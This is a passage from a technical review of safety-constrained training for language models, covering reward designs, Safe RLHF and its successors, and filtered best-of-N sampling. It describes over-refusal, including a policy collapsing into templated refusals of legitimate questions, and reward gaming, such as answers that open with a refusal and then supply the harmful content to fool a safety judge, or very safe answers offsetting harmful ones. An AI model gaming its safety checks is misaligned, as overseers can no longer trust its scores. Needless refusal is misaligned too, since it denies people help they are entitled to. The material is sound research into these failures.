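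In the basic version, an answer to a harmful prompt earned one minus the probability of harm, and an answer to any other prompt earned one minus the probability of refusal. This score covered more than safety, since refusing every prompt would lose most of the reward on more than half of them. But it didn't reward quality, so a curt reply to an ordinary question scored as well as a thorough one.

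A second version, labeled "with helpfulness" in the table, added Jev's rating of how well the answer fulfilled the request for every prompt outside the harmful set. A third kept the basic design but replaced the harm probability with a score of 1 if the probability was below 50% and 0 otherwise. Each version ran twice with different random seeds.

| Model and reward | Attack success on HarmBench | Win rate on AlpacaEval | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | Mean answer length in tokens |
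|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 50% by definition | 28.7% | 444 |
| Llama, basic | 4.0% / 15.3% | 22.7% / 34.1% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 183 / 283 |
| Llama, yes/no verdict | 16.3% / 16.7% | 27.5% / 33.9% | 9.0% / 24.0% | not reported |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7% / 3.3% | 59.4% / 53.2% | 42.8% / 22.9% | 316 / 307 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 50% by definition | 17.9% | 432 |
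| Qwen, basic | 5.3% / 4.7% | 16.8% / 19.7% | 47.8% / 76.9% | 171 / 221 |
| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7% / 11.7% | 44.1% / 46.5% | 70.2% / 26.6% | 301 / 297 |

Attack success is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval for which another model rated the trained policy's answer above the original model's. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

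The basic reward cut attack success in every run but made both models much less helpful. Llama refused fewer harmless prompts than before, so its drop in helpfulness came mostly from shorter answers, which went from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. Qwen's answers also got shorter, and it refused far more often despite the penalty for refusing.

Adding the helpfulness rating repaired most of the damage. Llama beat its original version on AlpacaEval even though its answers were still shorter, so a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the win. Qwen's win rate recovered but stayed below 50%. Attack success was no higher than under the basic reward in three of the four runs. Over-refusal remained, and Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem. No human checked the AlpacaEval verdicts.

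The yes/no verdict did worse because it discards differences that GRPO needs. Suppose eight answers to a harmful prompt have harm probabilities between 5% and 40%. The probability reward ranks them, while the yes/no reward gives each of them 1, so every advantage is zero. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, when the policy is safe with probability $p$:

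$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a policy is safe 99% of the time, only about 8% of its groups of eight responses will contain an unsafe one. In the other groups, every response gets the same yes/no verdict, so the policy gets no safety signal. A policy that is almost always unsafe has the same problem, and most of its groups give it no push towards safety. Lee and colleagues found that 92% of Llama's harmful-prompt groups carried no signal with the yes/no verdict, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability of harm. The verdict also gives a policy no reason to reduce that probability below 49%.

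On HarmBench, the yes/no version was clearly worse in only one of the two runs. Stronger evidence comes from answers that Jev passed with at least 93% confidence but a second judge, Qwen3Guard, rated unsafe. Under the probability reward, these answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts in one Llama run and from 1.74% to 1.30% in the other. Under the yes/no verdict, they rose from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. Qwen3Guard probably inflates these percentages. When two people checked answers from other probability-reward runs, only 13.3% of the passes that Qwen3Guard had flagged were harmful according to the final labels, and the two annotators often disagreed.

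Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 answers that people had labelled harmful, but it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Sending its uncertain cases to a stronger judge can't catch these misses, because Jev isn't uncertain about them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of ten confident misses in the human check.

The safety signal was gamed in a more recognisable way when Lee and colleagues used a different judge, the open safety classifier WildGuard. In one run, the rate of answers that WildGuard confidently passed but the model gpt-oss-120b judged harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal, which is an easy way to look safe, and then supplied what the user had asked for. The size of the effect is uncertain because Qwen3Guard missed nearly all of these answers and no human checked the runs.

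### Products and gates

Multiplying helpfulness by safety keeps a policy from earning reward by saying nothing, because a useless answer scores zero however safe it is. But on a harmful prompt, a refusal scores 0 × 1 and full compliance scores 1 × 0, so both get zero. If the judge gives the harmful answer even 0.05 for safety, compliance scores higher than refusal. A developer can avoid this by counting a good refusal as helpful, or by using different rules for harmful and harmless prompts.

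With a gate, the model receives one reward only when another passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only when the mathematical answer was correct. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and changes to the length weight began to have predictable effects. The share of over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, because wrong answers no longer received a reward for being short.

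Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, combine gates with a sum. Their model can look up written safety rules before it answers, and its reward is

$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

The gate $P_h$ is zero if the model pretends to have looked up rules, and $P_f$ is zero if the format is broken. $R_s$ rewards safety, $R_c$ rewards compliance with harmless prompts that sound alarming, and $P_r$ subtracts 0.4 for each faulty lookup. On an alarming but harmless prompt, a safe, compliant answer scores 1.5, an unsafe, compliant answer scores 1.0, and a refusal scores 0.5. Unsafe answers to harmless prompts are probably rare, so this may do little damage, but it is plainly wrong to score an unsafe answer above a refusal.

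The gates also have side effects. An unsafe answer to a harmful prompt with one faulty lookup scores −0.4, but if it also breaks the format, the score rises to 0. The gate against pretended lookups applies only to answers given without a real one, so looking up the rules removes the risk of a zero from that gate. During training, the model drifted towards constant lookups. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the large number of lookups in the sampled answers, and the gate may have added to it. When they subtracted 0.1 for each lookup on harmless prompts, the model stopped looking up the rules on those prompts altogether within 50 steps. Skipping lookups is the best strategy under this penalty if a lookup rarely changes the score by 0.1.

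The final method gives more weight to whichever behaviour is rarer in a group. The 4-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 65.66% before any training to 98.87%, with over-refusal unchanged at about 6%. Plain GRPO with the same reward did slightly better on both (99.08% and 4.42%) but worse on general reasoning. Qwen3Guard both supplied the safety reward in training and graded the results, so a policy that had learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's mistakes would also have scored well.

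*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varies the weights by prompt, for models that read images as well as text. GPT-4o rated example answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2, and chose weights for each prompt, from all helpfulness for an innocent question to all harmlessness for a dangerous one. A reward model then learned to predict the weighted score. The weighting works as a soft gate, and it removes the incentive to refuse innocent questions as long as the reward model recognises them as innocent.

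The rating scale accidentally favours explained refusals over excellent harmless answers when a prompt looks risky enough. For harmlessness, a bare refusal and an ordinary harmless answer both score 0, while a refusal with a thoughtful explanation scores 2. If a somewhat risky question has weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, an excellent harmless answer that scores 2 for helpfulness totals 0.6, while an explained refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness totals 1.4.

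Wen and colleagues saw a policy collapse into refusals when they used a simpler reward model that predicted only one overall score. That policy gave templated refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike, and its helpfulness win rate against the original model fell to 13.94%. With a reward model that also learned the two separate scores, the win rates were 62.65% for helpfulness and 67.91% for harmlessness. GPT-4o both rated the training data and judged these comparisons, so any bias toward explained refusals in both roles would have raised the harmlessness figure without being detected.

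## Safe RLHF: a learned cost and a limit on average harm

A developer who uses fixed weights has to guess before training how heavily to penalize harm. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer sets a limit on harm instead, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until the policy meets that limit. Most later work on limits for chatbots either builds on this design or criticizes it.

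### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Labelers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, but found it hard to keep the two apart, so the researchers wrote guides to explain the difference. Some of the harm categories have little to do with danger, such as the one for controversial topics and politics. A labeler might mark a fair comparison of two parties' tax plans as harmful under that category, and training on such labels discourages a policy from giving one.

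The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safe/unsafe marks together train the cost model $C$. For a pair in which labelers judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_1\,C(y_1)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_2\,C(y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the sign $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked harmful and $-1$ for one marked safe. Training makes this number smaller. The ranking term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost, and the two sign terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. A safe answer with a cost of −2 adds only 0.13 to the loss through its sign term, while the same answer with a cost of +2 adds 2.13.

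Rankings alone don't determine where zero should be, because adding 100 to every cost leaves all the differences, and so the ranking term, unchanged. The safe/unsafe marks set the zero point, which Dai and colleagues describe as the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The sign terms also let us read a cost roughly as a probability, since $\sigma(C)$ estimates the chance that a labeler would call the answer harmful. A cost of 0 means 50%, −3 means about 5%, and +5 means over 99%.

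### A price that moves during training

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because a chatbot can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt, so they limited the average cost instead, as in the constrained decision process.

If $J_r$ is the expected helpfulness score, $J_c$ the expected cost, $d$ the limit and $\lambda$ the multiplier, the problem becomes

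$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

The bracketed term is positive when the policy exceeds the limit, which raises $\lambda$, and negative when the policy is below the limit, which lowers $\lambda$.

In practice, training alternates between the two players. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the two models score the answers, and the policy takes a small step towards a higher value of $(r-\lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, where $r$ and $c$ are an answer's two scores. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the size of the steps steady. At $\lambda=1$ the two scores count equally, and at $\lambda=4$ helpfulness counts for 20% and cost for 80%. The price then changes according to the recent average cost $\bar C_k$:

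$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-d)$$

Updating the logarithm of the Lagrange multiplier keeps the multiplier positive, but also makes it change slowly when it is low. With the rate of 0.04 from the later training rounds and an average cost 2 above the limit, a multiplier of 5 rises to about 7.5 in one update, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.101. If the violation stayed constant, the multiplier would take a little over 110 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1. A policy that has been comfortably safe for a long time could therefore become harmful for a while before the multiplier rose enough to counter it.

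Alternating updates don't always settle on one policy. In the three-policy example, policy A has a reward of 10 and causes harm in 4% of cases, while policy B has a reward of 7 and causes harm in 1%. The limit is 2%. When the penalty is below 1 per percentage point of harm, A scores higher, but it breaks the limit, so the penalty rises. Once the penalty passes 1, B scores higher, and because B is within the limit, the penalty falls again. A is two points over the limit and B is one point under, so the penalty rises about twice as fast as it falls, and training spends about a third of its time on A and two thirds on B. Harm averages 2% over the whole run, but when training stops, the final model is either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which gets less reward than the limit allows.

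Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the same objection to multiplier training in general. Such training guarantees the limit only on average over training, and nobody can average the parameters of a large model to recover the policy that the guarantee describes. The KL penalty reduces the problem because it makes the policy shift gradually as the multiplier changes. A single policy can then hold the right mixture if the multiplier changes slowly enough.

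### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new labels on the latest model's answers, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model with adversarial prompts and added the successful ones to the prompt set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

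On the evaluation prompts, labelers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In head-to-head comparisons judged by humans, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, human judges would be expected to prefer the final model's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

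The drop from 53% to 2% is large, and because people measured it, it isn't an artefact of the cost model. It is weaker evidence for the effect of the changing penalty weight, because each round also brought fresh labels, new attack prompts, new scoring models and more training. A tenth of the attack prompts also went into the evaluation set, so the test resembled the training. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones, measured on held-out labels, fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, after the attack prompts were added to the data.

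A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with training that used one of seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model with Alpaca. Training with weights of 0.5 and below neglected harmlessness, and training with weights of 5 and above neglected helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 led to improvements in both, but smaller ones than Safe RLHF achieved.

This result needs careful interpretation, because theory doesn't predict much of a gap between a multiplier that changes during training and the best fixed weight. With a KL penalty and a network flexible enough to represent any policy, some fixed weight produces exactly the policy that the average limit selects. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes a later method that calculates the best multiplier first and then trains the policy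 with it. The changing multiplier therefore probably did better because it found a good value, perhaps one between the seven fixed weights that the researchers tried, or because it took a better path to that value. Either would be useful, since testing each fixed weight takes a full training run.

In the final round, the model was already safe enough, so training tended to maintain its harmlessness and improve its helpfulness, which is the best strategy under a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues count this as a strength because it avoids needless refusals. It also means that a policy within the limit gets little credit for becoming safer.

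### What an average limit permits

Under the 2% limit in the three-policy example, the best mixture of A and B earns 8. If the developer relaxes the limit to 3%, the best mixture uses A two thirds of the time and earns 9. Each extra percentage point of permitted harm therefore adds one unit of reward, which matches the multiplier's final value of 1. An average limit above B's 1% trades more harm for more reward by design, even with perfect measurements.

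A developer who sets a limit of 2% has at least agreed to that percentage. Safe RLHF instead limits the average cost, and the cost of a single answer can be far below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one of its two answers is harmful. They call this *safety compensation* because the very safe answer offsets the harmful one.

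One very safe answer can offset several harmful ones. One answer at −10 and ten at +1 average exactly zero, so a model could meet the limit with ten harmful answers out of eleven. Lowering the limit to −3 doesn't prevent such offsetting, because an answer at −11 and one at +5 average −3. The cost model puts the chance of harm at 0.7% for a score of −5 and 0.005% for −10, a difference that hardly matters for safety. Yet the average gives that gap of 5 the same weight as the gap between a borderline answer at 0 and an almost certainly harmful one at +5.

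A policy can exploit the limit on average cost without any planning. Refusing an openly dangerous request may have a cost far below zero, which offsets the positive costs of helpful but mildly harmful answers elsewhere. This can happen even if the cost model scores every answer correctly, because the limit applies to the average rather than to each answer.

Peng and colleagues tested whether training produces this behaviour. They selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers had costs above zero. They then trained it with Safe RLHF five times, using different random seeds. The average cost stayed within the limit, but the number of harmful answers hardly fell, and about a third of each batch was still unsafe near the end of training. The formula predicts this result. When a policy already meets the limit, the weight on cost falls,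 so the policy gets little reward for fixing its remaining harmful answers. Because they picked the prompts to bring out the effect, the experiment is a good test of the mechanism but a poor guide to how often it occurs.

### Counting only positive costs

Peng and colleagues repair the rule by replacing each cost with

$$C^+(x,y)=\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}$$

Setting negative costs to zero turns the costs of −10 and +5 into 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. The method then requires the average of $C^+$ to be zero. Since $C^+$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if every value is zero, so this limit on the average requires every answer the policy gives to be on the safe side.

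Their method, RePO (rectified policy optimization), splits each batch into safe answers, whose cost is zero or below, and unsafe answers, whose cost is above zero. Training considers only helpfulness for the safe answers and uses $(r-\lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, as before, for the unsafe ones. After each batch, $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the average positive cost. Safe answers count as zero in this average, so it can't be negative and $\lambda$ never falls.

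The ordinary theory of multipliers fails here for the same reason. It usually requires at least one policy whose average is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an average of $C^+$ below zero. With a KL penalty, the best policy also multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor of $e^{(r-\lambda C^+)/\beta}$, which is tiny for a harmful answer but not zero for any finite multiplier $\lambda$. RePO also capped $\lambda$ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for the other model it trained, Llama3.2-3B. In practice, the strict limit therefore becomes a steep penalty on harmful answers. When $\lambda$ is 15, helpfulness counts for about 6% of the objective on an unsafe answer.

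| Starting model and training | Average cost | Answers with cost of zero or less | Answers GPT-4o judged safe | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, untrained | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
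| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF rows show safety compensation. The Alpaca model's average cost was −12.50, far below any limit a developer would set, yet its cost was above zero on more than 9% of prompts. RePO cut that share by more than half.

The same cost model trained the policies and produced the second and third columns, so those figures probably make the policies look safer than they are. As a partly independent check, GPT-4o scored answers mostly to other prompts, such as requests for hateful text and instructions that would get somebody hurt. It ranked the methods in the same order, but judged more than a quarter of RePO's answers unsafe on both models. The harder prompts may explain part of this, and errors in the cost model may explain the rest. None of the outside prompt sets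 tests over-refusal, so it is unclear how many harmless requests the RePO models refused.

Peng and colleagues' comparison with Safe RLHF reflects differences in training as well as the rectified cost, though they treat it as a test of the rectified cost alone. For Alpaca, they downloaded a finished Safe RLHF model instead of training one under the same conditions. For Llama, they trained both models but used a learning rate 2.5 times higher for RePO. Their experiment with the selected prompts is better evidence that the rectified cost helps, because it follows the specific failure the cost is meant to remove.

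RePO's rule counts an answer with a cost of −0.1 as fully safe, although the sign terms put its chance of being harmful at about 48%. If moving answers from −10 to −0.1 made them more helpful, training would favor the move, and small errors in the cost model would then matter. This didn't happen with the trained policies, whose average costs were below −12. They may have learned refusals or similarly cautious answers that happen to be far from the boundary. A developer who doesn't want to rely on this could move the threshold to −3 and count only costs above it.

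### A margin for error

A limit that holds on a batch of training prompts may fail on new ones by bad luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical margin. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a stricter limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its spread has to stay below the threshold. It then runs the finished policy on the reserved prompts and calculates

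$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of the $m$ reserved answers, $s$ their standard deviation and $t$ a number that depends on the chosen confidence. If the total is within the limit, the developer gets the policy. If not, the method returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the measured average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10, the limit is zero, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of approving a policy that breaks the limit. With 4,000 reserved answers, the upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −0.3, so the policy passes. With only 100 answers and the same average, the bound is about +0.8, so the policy fails. This is a sensible safeguard against small samples, which Safe RLHF lacks.

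The test doesn't prevent safety compensation, where answers with very low costs offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose a policy's answers have a cost of −10 half the time and +5 the other half. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so with 4,000 answers the average plus the confidence margin is about −2.35. The policy passes with high confidence even though it gives harmful answers to half its prompts. This is consistent with Chittepu and colleagues' theorem, because they define safety as average cost. The theorem also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as before, which an attacker won't.

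HC-RLHF also weakens the measurement of harm, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the sign terms. Without those terms, nothing ties a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, yet their experiments still use zero as the threshold for harm. The margin therefore gives high confidence about a cost whose zero point is close to arbitrary.

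The experiments do little to test the guarantee. In 30 small trials with an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. But every candidate passed the reserved test, so the trials included no rejections, and 30 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 9%. In another experiment, with one run per limit, Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF both met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. HC-RLHF trains against a stricter limit than the stated one, so a developer might get much the same result from Safe RLHF by setting a limit of −12 when −9 is enough.

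### A fixed penalty and a new cost model

Pandit and colleagues change both the enforcement and the measurement. Their method, CS-RLHF, drops the moving price and maximizes

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\{J_c(\pi)-d,\;0\}$$

with a fixed $\lambda$. This differs from an ordinary weighted sum because the penalty applies only to cost above the limit. In the three-policy example, any penalty above 1 per excess percentage point selects the mixture that earns 8. The developer no longer has to find the exact price, only one that is high enough.

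CS-RLHF's formula looks like RePO's, but it takes the maximum outside the average instead of inside it. If two answers have costs of −10 and +5, CS-RLHF averages them to −2.5 and applies no penalty. Pandit and colleagues say that their objective enforces safety on average, and argue that a limit on every answer would make training brittle.

They prove that if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a penalty of at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost within $\epsilon$ of the limit. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a reward of zero or more. If that reward can be negative, the same argument requires a penalty twice as large. In practice, they chose a moderate penalty by trial and error. A fixed penalty of 30 kept every tested answer within the safe range but made many of them much less helpful.

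The new cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people labeled safe or unsafe. It scores each answer between 0 and 1. Because no score can fall below 0, very safe answers can't offset an unlimited amount of harm. With a limit of 0.02 on the average score, at most about 2% of answers can score close to 1. If the classifier is right, the limit on the average is roughly a limit on the rate of harm, a benefit the paper doesn't emphasise.

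Pandit and colleagues give a different reason for the change. They argue that rankings can outweigh the safe/unsafe labels, because $K$ answers to a prompt produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. In their example, raters rank one safe answer as more harmful than another safe answer, whose cost is −0.9. With about five answers, the first answer gets a cost of +0.1, which wrongly classes it as unsafe. But Safe RLHF's loss includes both labels every time it includes a pair, so an answer's label counts as often as its comparisons do. With that ratio, the same calculation gives −0.45, so the rankings raise the answer's cost but it is still classed as safe.

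Their measurements are more persuasive than the example. People reviewed 1,000 answers from a CS-RLHF model. The new cost model rated 898 of them safe, and the reviewers agreed on 842. Safe RLHF's cost model rated only 230 safe, and the reviewers agreed on 217. About 94% of each model's safe ratings were right, but the older model rejected hundreds of safe answers. For instance, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply that refused to help and warned the user that social engineering is dangerous, apparently because of the words in it.

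Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Here, Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, whereas Peng and colleagues found that over 90% of such answers passed. The two teams must have used very different prompts or applied the cost model differently. The findings on classifiers also conflict directly. When Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with a safety classifier's raw score, harmlessness improved much less. But the two classifiers learned from different data, and CS-RLHF changed the penalty at the same time, so neither result shows which kind of cost model is better.

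In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, CS-RLHF did moderately better than Safe RLHF, winning about 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half a win. It appeared far safer on 120 attack prompts, giving 106 safe answers to Safe RLHF's 22, but CS-RLHF's own cost model judged which answers were safe. Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of the new cost model and the fixed penalty to future work.

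### Training directly on the labels

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a policy, which together take a lot of memory. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids separate scoring models by inverting the KL formula. An answer's reward determines how much its probability changes, so developers can calculate the reward from that change, up to a constant for each prompt. This lets them fit the policy directly to the rankings.

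Du and colleagues extend this to a limit on harm. They train one model on the helpfulness rankings and compute the reward from its probabilities. They then train a second model on the harm rankings, using a formula that includes this reward and a multiplier $\lambda$, which they update between rounds. This takes two trained models instead of three. They also prove bounds on how much reward the resulting model can lose and how far it can exceed the limit. The limit still applies to average harm, so safety compensation remains possible.

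SafeDPO, a 2025 method by Kim and colleagues, is simpler. As Du and colleagues describe it, SafeDPO finds pairs in which raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, reverses the preference, and runs ordinary DPO. In those pairs the safety label overrides any difference in helpfulness, and because the method doesn't average harm across answers, safe answers can't offset an unsafe one. It also has no cost model for a policy to exploit, though it learns only from answers already in the data. Du and colleagues report much better results for their own method and attribute SafeDPO's weaker results to inefficient learning about cost.

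| Method | Change to the rule or its enforcement | Change to the measurement | Would costs of −10 and +5 pass a limit of zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average limit with a moving price | Rankings plus safe/unsafe labels | Yes |
| RePO | **New rule**: only positive costs count | None | No |
| HC-RLHF | Stricter limit in training, then a reserved test | Drops the safe/unsafe labels | Yes, given enough answers |
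| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty above the average limit | **New classifier** with scores from 0 to 1 | Yes, but its own scores can't go below 0 |
| Primal-dual DPO | Same average limit, fewer models | No separate cost model | Yes |
| SafeDPO | **New rule**: the safe answer wins a mixed pair | Uses the labels directly | Not applicable, as it has no average |

RePO's rectified cost and CS-RLHF's classifier address different faults, and a developer could combine them. Even with a better classifier, a limit on average harm still lets safe answers offset harmful ones. A strict limit on every answer prevents this, but it still depends on how accurately the model scores each answer.

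### Judges and robots

Meta's constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), from 2024, also applies its limits to single answers. A set of judges, some fixed rules and some language models, decides whether each answer passes. One judge might check a mathematical result, and another whether the reply to a dangerous request is safe. Training makes answers that pass and have a high reward more likely, and answers that fail less likely. A very safe answer can't offset a harmful one but, as with Jev's yes/no verdicts, a policy gets no credit for moving from barely acceptable to clearly safe.

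SafeVLA, from 2025, applies the same mathematics to robot training, but its costs come from events in a simulator, such as collisions with fragile objects, rather than from a learned cost model. It trains models that take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. The training maximizes task success under a limit on expected cost, and a multiplier sets how much weight the cost gets. The simulator detects harmful events directly, but it counts only those that the designers listed.

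Counted events also can't be negative, which limits compensation, but runs without collisions can still make up for a run with many.

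## Filtering by a safety model, then choosing the highest reward

A developer can also apply a safety limit after training, when a user asks something. The system draws several answers from the trained model, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. If the safety model rejects all of them, the system returns nothing. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, an August 2026 paper by Akifumi Wachi, Takumi Tanabe and Youhei Akimoto, analyzes this procedure under the name *constrained best-of-N*, where N is the number of answers drawn.

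This procedure selects among the model's answers at use time, without any training. The probability that the model generates a given answer doesn't depend on N, so if harm rises with N, the selection must be the cause. The procedure therefore isolates a mechanism that training may share.

### Contamination and amplification

*Safety hacking* occurs when the returned answer passes the safety model but fails the true safety criterion. It requires two errors. The safety model must accept an unsafe answer (*contamination*), and the reward model must rank that answer above every safe one that passed. If the reward model tends to rank unsafe answers highest, they make up a larger share of the returned answers than of the answers that passed (*amplification*).

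Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers to some prompt are unsafe, pass the filter, and score higher than any safe answer the model could give. One of them among the N draws is enough for the system to return an unsafe answer, so

$$P(\text{safety hacking}) \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is at least 10% for 10 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. It can be higher because the system may also return another unsafe answer, for instance when no safe one passes the filter.

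Few prompts are likely to be this extreme, since safe answers sometimes score very well too. The general result therefore compares the two groups above some score $t$. Let $a$ be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes and scores above $t$, and let $u$ be the same chance for an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is then at least

$$(1-a)^N-(1-a-u)^N$$

which is the chance that no safe answer beats $t$ and at least one unsafe answer does. If the N draws contain on average 0.1 safe answers above $t$ and 3 unsafe ones, the probability is at least 86%. If we swap the two numbers, a matching upper bound puts it at no more than 15%. As N grows, the winning score climbs, and the outcome depends on which group still has answers at that height. When safe answers thin out sufficiently faster than unsafe ones, the probability of safety hacking approaches 1.

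### Why an accurate filter can still fail

Accuracy figures average over the answers a model usually gives, while best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score, however rare that answer is. Wachi and colleagues show how large this difference can be, using a hypothetical model with only two possible answers. It gives the safe answer 99.9% of the time and the unsafe one 0.1% of the time. The filter rates the safe answer correctly but rates the unsafe one just high enough to pass. The two answers are equally useful, but the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly too high.

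The system returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the draws, which has a 63% chance of happening with 1,000 draws and a 95% chance with about 3,000. This is true even though the filter is right 99.9% of the time, and however small the reward model's average error is. If the filter let through a tenth as many unsafe answers, ten times as many draws would still reach the same probabilities.

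In a less contrived simulation from the same paper, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe answers had a true value of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors were five times as widely spread on the unsafe ones. Safety hacking rose from 2.3% of returned answers with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true value fell from 0.79 to 0.20. With the same filter but equally spread errors on both groups, safety hacking fell to zero by 32 draws.

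### Results with language models

For the language-model test, Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 adversarial prompts. The main filter, Llama Guard 3, passed only answers it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. The main reward model was Beaver, the helpfulness scorer from the Safe RLHF project. They used a separate classifier from HarmBench as a proxy for the true safety criterion. They repeatedly doubled N from 1 to 256, and the table gives the results for N = 1 and N = 256.

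| Filter | Reward model | Safety hacking, N = 1 | Safety hacking, N = 256 | Part where no safe answer passed (N = 256) | Part where an unsafe answer outscored the safe ones (N = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The rates exclude cases in which the filter rejected every answer. With one draw there is nothing to rank, so all safety hacking at N = 1 is contamination. With more draws, a safe answer nearly always passed as well, but Beaver often scored an unsafe one higher. The rate from picking at random among the passing answers fell further below the best-of-N rate as N grew, so amplification explains the increase. Switching the reward model to Skywork, with the same answers and filter decisions, reversed the trend.

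A likely reason is that Beaver was trained only on helpfulness labels, which do little to penalize harm. Complying with a dangerous request looks more helpful than refusing it. Skywork was trained on general preferences, which probably penalize some harm too. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it's right, cleanly separating the two scores makes the reward model favor the unsafe answers that the filter misses.

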